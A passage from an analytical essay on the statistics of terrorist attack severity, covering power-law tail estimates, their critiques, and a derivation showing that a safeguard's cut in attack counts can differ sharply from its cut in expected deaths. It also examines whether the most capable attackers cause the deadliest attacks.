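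Pooling attacks that used different weapons can bias estimates of the far tail in either direction. When data combine several power laws, the one with the smallest exponent eventually dominates the tail, even if its attacks are rare. A curve that mostly reflects common bombings and shootings would then underestimate the probability of the largest attacks. The same curve could overestimate it if there is a limit to how many casualties the common weapons can cause.

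A separate assumption is that attacks are independent of one another. Schoenberg expects them to cluster in time and place, as earthquakes do. If each attack still had the same severity distribution, clustering would not change expected deaths, because the average of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts are independent. But it would change the chance of at least one very large attack. Margins of error that assume independence would also be too small, since 50 attacks from one campaign contain less information than 50 unrelated ones.

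Clauset and Woodard's margins of error may be too small. Cui and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated data for which the true chance of a catastrophic attack was known. The 90% intervals contained the true chance about 90% of the time in four of six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two.

The number of deadly attacks Clauset and Woodard counted rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The increase does little to undermine their historical estimate, which takes the number of attacks as given, but it matters a great deal for their forecasts. A change in severity would be a more serious problem. The share of deadly attacks that killed at least 10 people stayed at about 8% over those years, which is some evidence that severity was stable. In the 2007 paper, however, α was around 2 in most two-year periods before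 1998 and around 2.5 afterwards. The database began to include many more domestic attacks in 1998, so the shift may reflect a change in record-keeping rather than in the severity of attacks.

White uses American presidents to show the danger of relying on past rates. Assassins killed three of the ten who held office between 1865 and 1901. Someone forecasting from that record in 1902 would have expected about five assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was only one. The *Rejoinder* notes that the method does not strictly require independence, but it does not answer the objection about stationarity, the assumption that the process stays the same over time.

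Gill also points out that the data contain only attacks that took place. The fitted curve therefore describes severity after police, intelligence services and chance had stopped some plots. If prevention weakened especially for the most ambitious plots, future attacks could have a heavier tail than past ones.

### Newer data

*Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars* (Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel, 2018) avoids much of the pooling problem by fitting a separate power law to each of 273 armed conflicts from 1989 to 2016 and each of 60 terrorist groups from 1998 to 2016. In both sets the exponents cluster around 2.5, close to the pooled estimate for terrorism, so pooling alone did not create the pattern. The exponents still vary widely. The middle 95% of conflicts range from α = 1.6, which implies an infinite mean, to α = 4.0, at which the deadliest 1%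 of events would account for less than 5% of deaths. Some of this spread must come from small samples, since a conflict needed only 30 events to be included.

They also used the exponents from a third of the conflicts to predict, for each of the others, the ratio of events reaching a given size to events reaching 1.5 times or twice that size. Typically more than 80% of predictions were right for the ratio of events with at least 10 deaths to those with at least 20, and for the ratio of those with at least 20 to those with at least 40. Power laws gave narrower predictions than log-normals, with little or no loss of accuracy. The method did worse for the largest events, where data are scarce.

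They infer from this that even conflicts with only small events so far could produce very large ones. In 50 of the 273 conflicts, no event had killed more than 20 people. But their tests are weakest at the sizes this claim concerns, and some of the groups in those 50 conflicts may lack the means to kill more people at once.

Other work supports a heavy tail but not a universal exponent. *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019) reports power laws for deaths per attack within individual cities between 2002 and 2014. *Simple fusion-fission quantifies Israel-Palestine violence and suggests multi-adversary solution* (2024) puts α roughly between 2.0 and 2.5 for that conflict but cites values from 1.37 to 5.21 for conflicts and terrorism around the world. *Explaining conflict violence in terms of conflict actor dynamics* divides the war in Colombia into segments and finds exponents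 that vary around 2.5 depending on which armed actors were involved. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) assumes a power law and deliberately does not assess the fit, so its exponents are not further evidence of one.

*Spatio-temporal extreme event modeling of terror insurgencies* (2021) uses data on more than 190,000 attacks between 1970 and 2018. Casualties look heavy-tailed in the worst-hit countries, such as Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan, but the United States and the United Kingdom had too few attacks for the same analysis.

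Statisticians have also developed models that drop the assumptions Gill and Schoenberg questioned. In *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process*, Ross and Markwick (2026) use a model in which each extreme event temporarily raises the chance of further ones and severity can differ between the resulting clusters. On four real data sets, this model predicted held-out data better than the simpler versions they tried. Such a model can track a changing tail within the range of past events, but it must still extrapolate to larger ones.

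### Extending the curve to biological and chemical attacks

The exponent of 1.5 for chemical and biological attacks is the lowest in the weapons table and would imply an infinite mean. But it is based on 19 attacks, which killed or injured about 5,200 people. The sarin attack on the Tokyo underground accounts for 5,012 of them, or 96%, and almost all of those people survived. Clauset and colleagues warn that the Tokyo figure is too high and that the data are sparse. The other 18 attacks harmed about 200 people in total, so none of them caused a large epidemic.

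Even for injuries and deaths combined, the exponent is too uncertain to extrapolate very far. Its standard error is 0.2. If α is 1.5, one attack in 1,000 would kill or injure at least a million people. One standard error either way changes that to one in 16,000 (α = 1.7) or one in 63 (α = 1.3), a roughly 250-fold difference.

Clauset and Woodard estimate a 2.3% chance that a chemical or biological attack would have killed 2,749 people between 1968 and 2007. They explain that the estimate is low because such attacks have been rare at every size, which outweighs their heavy tail. They urge strong caution in reading it as a future risk, because that assumes the mix of weapons and the number of attacks stay the same.

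We cannot use the curves fitted to past terrorist attacks to estimate how often large biological attacks would occur. If the power law for all attacks (α = 2.4) continued indefinitely, an attack with a million deaths would occur about once in 400,000 years at the average rate from 1968 to 2007. The curve for international attacks (α = 1.93) gives about once in 7,000 years. But most of the data come from bombs and guns, which kill people who are nearby at the time, while a contagious pathogen can go on killing far away and months later. We cannot tell from past death tolls whether biological attacks have a far higher ceiling than the curves suggest or are so difficult that large ones are far rarer.

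### Epidemics, wars and cyber losses

The shape of the tail is also in dispute for natural epidemics, which might seem a better guide to how many people a pathogen could kill. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) challenges the idea that deaths per epidemic follow a power law with a tail exponent below 1, which would make the mean infinite. The fitted exponent rises with the threshold above which the tail is fitted. A log-normal, whose mean is finite, would produce this drift, but a power law with so low an exponent generally would not. The distribution of natural epidemics also does not show how often a deliberate release would start one.

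*Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) gives a density exponent of 1.48 ± 0.03 for deaths per disaster from 1900 to 2013, but its data combine epidemics with floods, earthquakes, transport accidents and many other kinds of disaster. Clauset and colleagues report 1.80 ± 0.09 for deaths per war. Both exponents are lower than the 2.4 for deaths per terrorist attack. But a war or an epidemic consists of many separate events over months or years, so we can't assume its exponent applies to single attacks.

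The difficulty with cyberattacks is the unit of measurement, because companies and insurers usually measure severity in money lost or personal records exposed. Even a precise exponent for those losses would not show how many people a cyberattack could kill, since an attack on a hospital may kill patients while causing smaller losses than a theft that kills nobody.

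## When fewer attacks means proportionally fewer deaths

A safeguard that stops half of all attacks at random also halves expected deaths. If the safeguard is selective, attacks and expected deaths can fall by different proportions. The gap depends on how selective the safeguard is and how unequal the death tolls are.

### Deriving the difference

Let X be the severity of a randomly chosen attack that would succeed without the safeguard, and let b(x) be the share of attacks of severity x that the safeguard removes. For example, if b(10) = 0.8, the safeguard removes 80% of the attacks that would have killed ten people. E[ ] means the average over all attacks, so E[X] is mean severity, and λ is the yearly rate of successful attacks without the safeguard.

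The safeguard removes a share E[b(X)] of attacks, which is the cut in frequency. Without it, expected annual casualties would be λE[X]. The attacks that it removes would have killed λE[b(X)X] people a year, because each one counts in proportion to its severity. Dividing the prevented deaths by the total cancels λ:

cut in expected deaths = E[b(X)X] / E[X]

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here this means that

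E[b(X)X] = E[b(X)] × E[X] + Cov(b(X), X)

Dividing both sides by E[X] gives

cut in expected deaths = cut in frequency + Cov(b(X), X) / E[X]

The covariance is positive if the safeguard tends to stop a larger share of deadlier attacks, negative if it tends to stop a smaller share, and zero if blocking has no linear relation to severity. In the invented year of 20 attacks, stopping the 19 small ones cuts the number of attacks by 95%, but the covariance term is −91.2 percentage points, so deaths fall by 3.8%.

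An equivalent formula uses mean severity:

share of deaths remaining = share of attacks remaining × (mean severity after / mean severity before)

An attack count gives only the first factor on the right.

The formulas require a finite mean, so a power law with α at or below 2 needs a cap on deaths. The variance can be infinite, because b(x) always lies between 0 and 1. The formulas cover only the attacks that a safeguard removes. If a blocked attacker carries out a different attack, the analyst has to add those deaths back.

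### Removing attacks at random

If a safeguard removes the same share c of attacks at every severity, then b(x) = c and the covariance is zero. Expected deaths then fall by exactly the same share, whether severity follows an exponential, a log-normal or a power law with a finite mean. A heavy tail alone therefore does not make attack frequency a bad measure.

Clauset and Woodard treat the severities of terrorist attacks as independent draws from one distribution. On that assumption, attacks picked without regard to severity are a fair sample, so removing them leaves mean severity unchanged. Expected deaths still fall in proportion to the number of attacks if attacks cluster in time or different groups have different typical death tolls, as long as the chance of stopping an attack is unrelated to how many people it would kill.

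That condition is still hard to meet, because prevention usually acts on particular groups, weapons or places. Gill, who objected to the assumption of a single distribution, points out that home-grown terrorism in Western Europe declined dramatically after the end of the Provisional IRA, the Baader-Meinhof group and others. When an organisation disappears, so do its attacks, which may have been more or less deadly than the average.

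Even when a safeguard stops attacks truly at random, only *expected* deaths fall in proportion. Suppose a safeguard has a 95% chance of stopping each attack in the invented year. Expected deaths fall by 95%, from 1,000 to 50, but the actual number is unlikely to be close to 50. There is a 95% chance that the safeguard stops the large attack, leaving about two deaths on average, and a 5% chance that it does not, leaving about 964.

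### What Clauset and Woodard's forecasts assume

The main historical evidence for proportionality comes from 1999 to 2006, when attacks rose 20-fold while the share of deadly attacks that killed at least ten people stayed at about 8%. Excluding Iraq and Afghanistan, deadly attacks peaked at 857 in 2002 and there were 673 in 2006, but the average share was similar, at 7.3%.

This evidence is weaker for the far tail. In 1999, 8% of deadly attacks would have been only about 15 attacks, too few to show a moderate change in the share. The data contain only one attack that killed thousands, and attacks that kill ten people reveal little about attacks that large. The record also mostly shows what happened when wars added attacks, and a safeguard may remove a different mix of attacks from the one wars added.

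Clauset and Woodard used the stable share to forecast the chance that at least one attack would kill 2,749 or more people between 2012 and 2021. They considered three scenarios: 400 deadly attacks a year (about the average for 1998 to 2002), 2,000 (the level in 2007), and 10,000.

| Tail model | 400 attacks a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 7% | 31% | 82% |
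| Log-normal | 4% | 19% | 64% |

The expected number of very large attacks depends on the choice of tail, but under all three models it rises in proportion to the total number of attacks. The chance of at least one very large attack rises more slowly, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. If attacks are independent, a chance p of at least one corresponds to an expected number of −ln(1 − p). Under the power law that gives 0.12, 0.62 and 2.9 very large attacks, a roughly fivefold increase for each fivefold increase in attacks. The log-normal gives 0.04, 0.21 and 1.0, which are also roughly fivefold increases.

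Under the power law, cutting attacks by 80%, from 10,000 a year to 2,000, prevents about four-fifths of very large attacks. But it only halves the chance of at least one such attack, from 94% to 46%. Someone who looked only at this exceedance probability would underrate the reduction.

Clauset and Woodard conclude that fewer attacks would probably lower the chance of a catastrophic one, and that this chance is unlikely to fall much without a large drop in deadly attacks. Their forecasts aren't evidence for that conclusion, because the method assumes it. All three scenarios use the same severity distribution and the same 8.3% share of attacks with at least ten deaths. The model also leaves out who carries out attacks and how governments prevent them. Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that large attacks might become rarer faster than small ones, which would make their estimates too high.

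### How little one decade tests

No terrorist attack between 2012 and 2021 is known to have killed 2,749 people. One of the deadliest was the massacre of air force cadets from Camp Speicher in Iraq in June 2014. Iraq Body Count reports 625 to 1,566 deaths in *625-1566 air force cadets executed by ISIS near Saddam's former palace*. Even the lower figure exceeds the roughly 500 deaths at Sinjar in 2007, the second-deadliest attack in Clauset and Woodard's data.

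It is unclear which scenario came closest. START's *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020), from the University of Maryland consortium that runs the Global Terrorism Database, counts nearly 17,000 attacks worldwide in 2014 and nearly 8,500 in 2019. These totals include attacks that killed nobody. About 39% of the attacks in the database from 1970 to 2007 were deadly. If that share still held, there were roughly 6,600 deadly attacks in 2014 and 3,300 in 2019, between the middle and highest scenarios. But Clauset and Woodard based their scenarios on the RAND-MIPT database, which counts fewer attacks, so this comparison may understate how close the middle scenario came.

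Mohler had expected the middle scenario. He fitted a model in which the rate of attacks drifts but tends to return to a long-run average, and used it to forecast 1,000 to 3,000 attacks with at least ten deaths over the decade, a range that includes the roughly 1,650 implied by the middle scenario. He also noted that uncertainty about the number of attacks contributed more to the wide range of forecasts than the choice of tail model did.

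With 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the chance of a decade without a very large attack was 54% under the power law and 81% under the log-normal. Someone who had thought the two models equally likely would give the log-normal a probability of about 60% after one such decade. It would take between seven and eight such decades in a row to favour the log-normal by 20 to 1. With 10,000 attacks a year, one decade without a very large attack would be stronger evidence, because the chance of it was 6% under the power law and 36% under the log-normal. In either case, the result is evidence about the shape of the tail and provides almost none about whether deaths fall in proportion to attacks. An analyst could test that only by comparing periods with different numbers of attacks.

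### How attacks and deaths have moved together

Annual totals allow a rough comparison of changes in attacks and deaths. According to START, attacks worldwide fell by 50% between 2014 and 2019 and deaths fell by 54%, which is close to proportional. But from 2010 to 2014, attacks increased 3.5-fold while deaths increased 5.7-fold, according to Global Terrorism Database totals reproduced in Sizzltek's *Number of terrorist incidents by country*. The average rose from 1.6 to 2.6 deaths per attack, though changes in how researchers collected reports may explain part of the increase.

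National figures diverge much more. The three national comparisons below are from START.

| Place and period | Change in attacks | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| World, 2010–2014 | +250% | +468% |
| World, 2014–2019 | −50% | −54% |
| Mali, 2018–2019 | −16% | +41% |
| Cameroon, 2018–2019 | −38% | +28% (victims only) |
| Burkina Faso, 2018–2019 | +127% | +587% |

In Mali, deaths rose because six attacks in 2019 each killed more than 30 people, which no attack had done in previous years. In Burkina Faso, attacks with at least ten deaths rose from two to 25, or from about 3% of all attacks to 16%, whereas Clauset and Woodard found that the worldwide share was stable.

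Counting dead attackers can also distort the comparison. Between 2018 and 2019, Taliban attacks rose by 9%, while total deaths in those attacks fell by 11%. Deaths among victims also rose by 9%, and the total fell only because fewer Taliban fighters died.

Worldwide, deaths may look proportional to attacks because differences between countries partly cancel out. The ratio also changes over longer periods. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the average at around three deaths per attack in 2015 and below two in 2021, so deaths fell faster than attacks over those years. None of these figures isolates the effect of a preventive measure, because wars, territory and organisations were changing at the same time. They do show that deaths per attack can change substantially, which a count of attacks alone would miss.

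### When the deadliest attacks get through

At the other extreme from random removal, a safeguard could stop only the least severe attacks. Suppose severity follows a power law with α = 2.4 and a minimum of one death, and the safeguard removes the least severe 90% of attacks, those that kill up to about five people. By the concentration formula, the remaining 10% cause about 52% of expected deaths, so the safeguard prevents about 48%. Mean severity rises from 3.5 deaths per attack to 18.

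If α is 1.93 and no attack can kill more than a billion people, removing the least severe 90% of attacks removes only about 6% of expected deaths.

The table shows the smallest and largest possible cuts in expected deaths for a given cut in attacks. The smaller figure applies when the safeguard stops only the least deadly attacks, and the larger when it stops only the deadliest. All three distributions start at one death, and the exponential has the same mean as the power law with α = 2.4.

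| Attacks removed | Exponential | Power law, α = 2.4 | Power law, α = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3–26% | 3–52% | 1–81% |
| 50% | 25–75% | 18–82% | 6–94% |
| 90% | 74–97% | 48–97% | 19–99% |
| 99% | 96–99.7% | 73–99.7% | 34–99.9% |

Even under the exponential, the share of expected deaths a safeguard removes depends on which attacks it stops, and a heavier tail widens the range of possible results. A safeguard that removes 90% of attacks removes at least 74% of expected deaths under the exponential, but the minimum falls to 19% with α = 2.1. In that case, even removing 99% of attacks might leave two-thirds of expected deaths.

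Real safeguards are unlikely to divide attacks so cleanly. For a gentler pattern, suppose that b(x) = x^(−0.1). This safeguard stops every attack that would kill one person, 79% of those that would kill ten, 63% of those that would kill 100 and half of those that would kill 1,000. For a power law that starts at one death, the averages are

cut in attacks = (α − 1) / (α − 0.9)

cut in expected deaths = (α − 2) / (α − 1.9)

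The same safeguard reduces attacks by 93% and expected deaths by 80% when α = 2.4, but reduces attacks by 92% and expected deaths by only 50% when α = 2.1. The heavier tail causes nearly all of the difference in the safeguard's effect on deaths.

Recorded death tolls also vary enough, even without a fitted curve, that it matters which attacks a measure prevents. Martens, Sainudiin and colleagues (2014), in *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks*, found that attacks with at least 21 deaths made up 3.5% of attacks in the Global Terrorism Database and caused half of all deaths. A measure that prevented all attacks with fewer than 21 deaths would have cut attacks by 96.5% and deaths by half.

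Terrorism in the United States from 2015 to 2019 shows how a policy could selectively prevent more deadly or less deadly attacks without targeting severity. START reports that attackers used firearms in 27% of attacks, and that these attacks accounted for 95% of the 286 deaths among victims. Preventing all of them would therefore have cut deaths by 95%, while preventing all the other attacks, 73% of the total, would have cut deaths by about 5%. Both calculations assume that nobody switches weapons, which is a strong assumption for real policies.

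Martens and colleagues also found that terrorist groups tended to attack more often and kill more people per attack before a highly lethal attack. Groups that never carried out a highly lethal attack did not show this escalation. This pattern could make attack counts more useful. If stopping a group early also prevents its later, deadlier attacks, preventing a few small attacks could save many more lives than those attacks would have taken. The finding doesn't establish this, because a group's growing strength might cause both kinds of escalation, and stopping one attack might not slow that growth.

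### Two hypothetical safeguards

A safeguard acts on requests and accounts, without information about how many people an attack would have killed. It is still selective if it stops some kinds of attackers more often than others and those kinds differ in how many people they kill.

Suppose that, without safeguards, one AI-assisted attack succeeds each year on average. Novices carry out 95% of these attacks and kill ten people each time. Capable attackers carry out the other 5% and kill 10,000. Mean severity is then

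0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 509.5 deaths

Safeguard A blocks 95% of novice attacks and 10% of capable ones. Safeguard B blocks 10% of novice attacks and 90% of capable ones. For A, the calculation is

cut in attacks = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.9075

cut in expected deaths = (0.95 × 9.5 + 0.10 × 500) / 509.5 = 0.116

The same calculation for B gives 0.14 and 0.885.

| | No safeguard | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
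|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year | 1 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Mean severity | 510 | 4,870 | 68 |
| Expected annual casualties | 510 | 450 | 59 |
| Cut in attacks | – | 91% | 14% |
| Cut in expected deaths | – | 12% | 89% |
| Chance of a capable attack within ten years | 39% | 36% | 5% |

The covariance term is −79 percentage points for A and +75 for B. B prevents more than seven times as many expected deaths as A, but any measure that counts attacks equally would rank A far above B. A only slightly raises the chance that no capable attacker succeeds in ten years, from 61% with no safeguard to 64%. It would still look good in most decades, because an observer would see at most a few small attacks.

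Safeguard A still prevents about 59 expected deaths a year, 50 of them by stopping one in ten capable attacks. If A and B worked independently, adding B would increase the reduction in expected deaths from 12% to 91%, but the reduction in attacks only from 91% to 95%, so a chart of blocked attacks would show only a minor improvement.

The ranking holds for a wide range of assumptions. With the other numbers unchanged, B prevents more deaths than A whenever a capable attack kills more than about 200 people. If a capable attack does kill 10,000 people, B still prevents more deaths even when capable attackers carry out only one attack in 900.

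The exact percentages are less robust because the example assumes that an attacker's capability completely determines the death toll. Suppose instead that one successful novice attack in 100 also kills 10,000 people, through luck or an unusually vulnerable target. A would then cut expected deaths by 25% and B by 76%. The more often novice attacks kill very large numbers of people, the closer A's cut in deaths comes to its cut in attacks.

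## Whether the deadliest attacks come from the most capable attackers

In the example of safeguards A and B, a capable attacker killed 1,000 times as many people per attack as a novice. In actual terrorism, the link between capability and deaths per attack is much weaker. Large and experienced groups kill more people than small ones, but mainly because they attack more often. Individuals with simple weapons have also carried out some very deadly attacks. Attacks that kill thousands may well require an organisation, but the evidence for this is a handful of cases.

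### Capability and intent

Capability is what attackers could do if they tried. It depends on skill, money, people, secrecy and time, and gaining one can mean losing another. Lawfare's *The Foreign Policy Essay* points out that a lone attacker has to find a target, gather supplies, scout the location and carry out the attack without help, whereas a group such as al-Qaeda can divide the work. But each extra person might talk or turn out to be an informant. A longer plot also gives the police more time to discover it.

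Death tolls reflect attackers' intent as well as their capability. Turner, Chermak and Freilich note that the great majority of terrorist attacks kill nobody and that some movements explicitly try to avoid killing. Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, suggest that a group might hold back because a very severe attack can bring harsh repression and repel sympathisers. If many capable groups hold back, capability will seem to matter less than it would for a group that wanted to kill as many people as possible.

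### Which groups kill the most people

In *The Nature of the Beast*, Asal and Rethemeyer (2008) related the lethality of terrorist organisations to their characteristics using negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary widely. Size, ideology, control of territory and connections to other groups were important predictors, but state sponsorship, age and the characteristics of the home country were not.

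*Friends, Enemies, and Rivals*, a follow-up by Asal, Phillips and Rethemeyer, studied 580 organisations between 1998 and 2007, using 3,404 yearly records to model how many people each organisation killed per year. The table converts the coefficients of its best-fitting model into percentages.

| Characteristic of the group | Associated change in deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Both religious and ethnonationalist | +111% |
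| Involved in smuggling | +48% |
| Each additional rival | +28% |
| Each tenfold step in size | +13% |
| Each additional ally | +8% |
| Each additional year of age | +1% |
| State sponsorship, control of territory | no clear effect |

Size has a modest effect. The model predicts that a group with at least 10,000 members will kill about 42% more people a year than one with fewer than 100, three size categories below. This estimate may be too low, because the researchers put every group of unknown size in the smallest category. The model also adjusts for having allies and for smuggling, both of which may be easier for large groups.

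Some of the stronger associations have more to do with motive than with capability. Asal and colleagues argue that allies supply weapons and knowledge, while rivals give a group a reason to kill more people to stand out. Having a rival is associated with an increase in lethality more than three times as large as the increase associated with having an ally. Causation could also run the other way, since groups that kill many people may make more enemies.

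Territory mattered only in the first paper, and age only in the second. A bigger limitation for the second premise is that both papers explain how many people a group kills in total rather than per attack. A group that kills 100 people a year may do so in one attack or in fifty.

### Size, experience and deaths per attack

Clauset and Gleditsch analysed the number of attacks separately from their severity. They took 10,335 attacks between 1968 and 2008 that the MIPT database attributes to 910 organisations, and put each organisation's attacks in chronological order. They could then compare organisations at the same point in their histories, such as after the first attack or the tenth.

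Groups tended to attack more often over time. The median wait for the next attack fell from 124 days after a group's first attack to 35 days by its twelfth and 21 days by its twenty-fifth. The paper's explanation is that attacks attract recruits, who form new cells that plan attacks in parallel, so the group attacks more often even though each attack takes as long to prepare as before.

Deaths per attack did not rise as groups gained experience. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by groups with more than 100 attacks behind them killed 5.1. The correlation between experience and severity was −0.024, which is not distinguishable from zero. Severity did not increase even though Clauset and Gleditsch counted several attacks by one group on the same day as a single attack, which would tend to inflate the severity of attacks by the busiest groups.

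There is less evidence on size. Experts had estimated the maximum size of 381 groups to the nearest order of magnitude, but only 80 of them had carried out at least two deadly attacks between 1998 and 2005. Clauset and Gleditsch tested whether the severity of a group's deadliest attack helped predict its size, after adjusting for how many attacks it had carried out and how quickly. The adjustment is necessary because a group that attacks more often will tend to have a deadlier worst attack even if its attacks are no deadlier on average.

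They found no significant link (coefficient 0.15, standard error 0.16), but the estimate doesn't rule out a substantial one. Attackers whose worst attack was ten times as deadly had about 1.4 times the odds of being in a larger size category, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.9.

A deadly attack by a small, inexperienced group is just as likely to be extremely severe as one by a large, experienced group, according to a study that Clauset and Woodard cite as a sign that the power law holds whatever the group's size or experience. Groups that attack more often are still more likely to carry out at least one extremely severe attack. According to the curve fitted to all attacks, about 0.3% of deadly attacks kill at least 100 people. At that rate, a group that carries out five deadly attacks has a 1.5% chance of at least one that severe, and a group that carries out 100 has a 26% chance.

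The findings on group size therefore don't conflict. Large groups can kill more people in total simply by attacking more often, which is how Clauset and Gleditsch reinterpret Asal and Rethemeyer's result.

The findings on ideology are harder to reconcile. Clauset and Gleditsch found that religious groups increased the pace of their attacks fastest, but that average severity differed little between ideologies. Asal and colleagues cite the economist Eli Berman's figures that religious groups on the US government's terrorist list killed more than five people per attack, while secular groups on the list killed 1.3. Both results could be right if attacks by religious groups are more likely to kill at least one person, because Clauset and Gleditsch compared only deadly attacks.

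If capability affects only how often groups attack, stopping one attack by a large group saves no more lives on average than stopping one by a small group, so attack counts are a fair guide to deaths. A count of banned accounts or disrupted groups would still be misleading, because stopping a large group prevents many more attacks than stopping a small one.

This null result has limits. Only 29% of the attacks in the database are linked to a named organisation. Averages and correlations mostly reflect common attacks that kill a few people, so they can't show whether attacks that kill thousands need unusual capability. A group's size and past attacks are also only part of its capability, so ten trained chemists planning their first attack would count as a small, inexperienced group.

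### A model in which larger cells kill more people

Clauset and Wiegel (2009), in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, assume that severity does grow with the number of attackers. They extend an earlier model by the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues, which works as follows:

1. There is a large, fixed pool of people inclined towards terrorism. New people immediately replace any who die or leave.
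2. Everyone in the pool belongs to a cell, which may consist of one person.
3. Any two cells can merge. The chance is proportional to the product of their sizes, which is the number of possible personal links between them.
4. Any cell with more than one member can break up into single individuals.
5. Every cell is equally likely to attack, and the number of deaths is proportional to the number of people in the cell.

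Mergers build large cells out of small ones, and break-ups return their members to the bottom. Over time the number of cells of each size settles down. If n_k is the number of cells with k members, the mergers that create such cells must then balance the mergers that use them up:

½ × Σ (i × n_i)(j × n_j) = k × n_k × Σ (j × n_j)

The sum on the left covers all pairs of sizes i and j that add up to k, and the sum on the right covers every size j. Break-ups don't appear because, in a large pool, they remove far fewer cells of any given size than mergers do. This is why the details of how cells break up make no difference to the result. Solving the equation gives, for large k,

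n_k ∝ k^(−5/2)

With 2,000 people, half would be on their own, and there would be 125 pairs, about 42 groups of three and about 20 groups of four. Among larger cells, doubling the size makes a cell about 5.7 times rarer. Cells have no typical size because the same merging rule applies at every size. Since deaths are proportional to cell size, severity follows a power law with α = 2.5, close to the 2.4 in the terrorism data.

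The match only weakly supports the second premise because the fifth step assumes that larger cells kill more. The exponent also depends on how deaths grow with cell size. If they grew with the square root of cell size, the same model would give α = 4, and if they grew with size to the power of 1.5, α = 2. Clauset and Wiegel say that testing the assumption directly seems impossible without data from inside terrorist organisations.

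Clauset and Gleditsch argue that their own results count against the model. If the number of members limits the number of deaths, small organisations should not produce very severe attacks. The objection is reasonable but not decisive, because a cell in the model is not an organisation. A large organisation may consist of many small cells, and cells from different organisations may work together.

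They consider two other explanations that fit their results. One is the 2007 toy model, in which longer planning makes an attack potentially deadlier but less likely to go ahead. Time and secrecy are both parts of capability, so the deadliest attacks could still come from the most capable attackers under this explanation. In the other, population density varies enormously from place to place and attackers prefer crowded targets. The heavy tail then comes from where people gather, even if all attackers are equally capable.

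### Lone attackers and groups

Lone attackers usually have less money and labour than groups, so comparing the two is another rough test. In *Deadlier in the U.S.?*, Phillips (2015) found that attacks by organisations were generally far deadlier in 15 developed countries between 1970 and 2010. In Good Authority's *Are lone wolves or terrorist groups more deadly* (2016), he reports raw averages of almost one death per group attack and about half as many per lone attack. War on the Rocks reports similar figures from the researcher Ramón Spaaij, who found 0.62 deaths per lone attack and 1.6 per attack of any kind in the countries he studied.

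All these averages include attacks that killed nobody. Groups may have higher averages partly because a larger share of their attacks kill someone. Clauset and Gleditsch's comparison would not capture this because it covers only deadly attacks.

In the United States, lone attackers were generally deadlier than groups. Phillips argues that American surveillance and policing make organised plots especially difficult, so avoiding detection helps an attacker more than having accomplices does. He also suggests that easier access to high-capacity weapons may help explain why American lone attackers kill more people than those elsewhere. An attacker who can buy an effective weapon needs less skill.

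Turner and colleagues tried to hold intent constant by studying 230 homicides by American extremists. Members of formal or informal groups caused just over 60% as many deaths as lone attackers, and people who acted with others outside any clear group caused 40% as many. Most of these differences were marginal. A homicide also shows an intent to kill someone, but not necessarily to kill many people. And the analysis adjusted for weapon type and the number of attackers, two of the main ways a capable group could cause more deaths.

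### Skilled attackers with few victims, and the reverse

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, had the capability and intent to kill on a large scale, with thousands of members, great wealth, trained scientists and years to work. Its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo underground injured thousands of people but killed about a dozen, and its attempts to use biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone. Despite its money and people, Aum lacked the specific skills its weapons required.

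In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory, had acted alone. He died before any trial, and a National Research Council committee later found that the origin of the anthrax could not be determined from the scientific evidence alone. If the FBI was right, a person with rare skill and access killed fewer people than many gunmen have. But the sender told some recipients to take antibiotics, and so may not have wanted to kill as many people as possible. The low death toll is therefore weak evidence of how many people someone with the same skill could kill if that were their aim.

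Attackers with simple means have killed far more. A lone gunman killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, and a man driving a lorry killed 86 in Nice a month later. In 2003 an arsonist set fire to an underground train in Daegu, South Korea, killing 192 people, most of them on a second train that stopped alongside. That death toll depended more on the setting and the emergency response than on the arsonist's skill. The fitted tail for firearms is also slightly heavier than the one for explosives, although bombs usually take more expertise.

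The very largest attacks, however, seem to have come from more capable groups. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 carried simple weapons, but they had an organisation, money and long preparation behind them. The Sinjar bombing involved several coordinated truck bombs, and the Islamic State controlled territory and held hundreds of prisoners when it carried out the Camp Speicher massacre. Clauset and Wiegel cite 11 September as a sign that extremely severe attacks often need more people and resources, but they call such evidence anecdotal.

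### When harm spreads by itself

In an epidemic, infected people spread the disease without further action by the attacker. The outcome depends heavily on the reproduction number R, the average number of people each case infects.

If R is 0.5, each initial case leads to an average of two cases in total, including itself. Ten times as many initial cases then means ten times as many infections, so the scale of the release matters. If R is 2 and neither behaviour nor policy changes, the standard textbook model predicts that about 80% of a large population will become infected, whether the epidemic began with ten cases or a hundred. The death toll then depends on the pathogen, people's immunity and the public health response, and very little on who started the epidemic. Natural epidemics, which have no attacker, have killed millions of people.

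Capability still affects whether someone can start an epidemic, and with which pathogen. Aum's failures suggest that starting an epidemic was difficult, at least in the 1990s. But a less capable person who managed it through luck or someone else's help could cause as many deaths as an expert using the same pathogen.

Self-propagating malware can work in a similar way. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that disrupted thousands of computers, a sizeable part of the internet at the time, apparently without meaning to cause such damage. The WannaCry malware of 2017 reached about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. It spread using a hacking tool leaked from the US National Security Agency, so its makers relied on a capability others had developed. Both programs spread widely, but neither case shows that malware can kill as many people as an epidemic.

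### Where the premise holds

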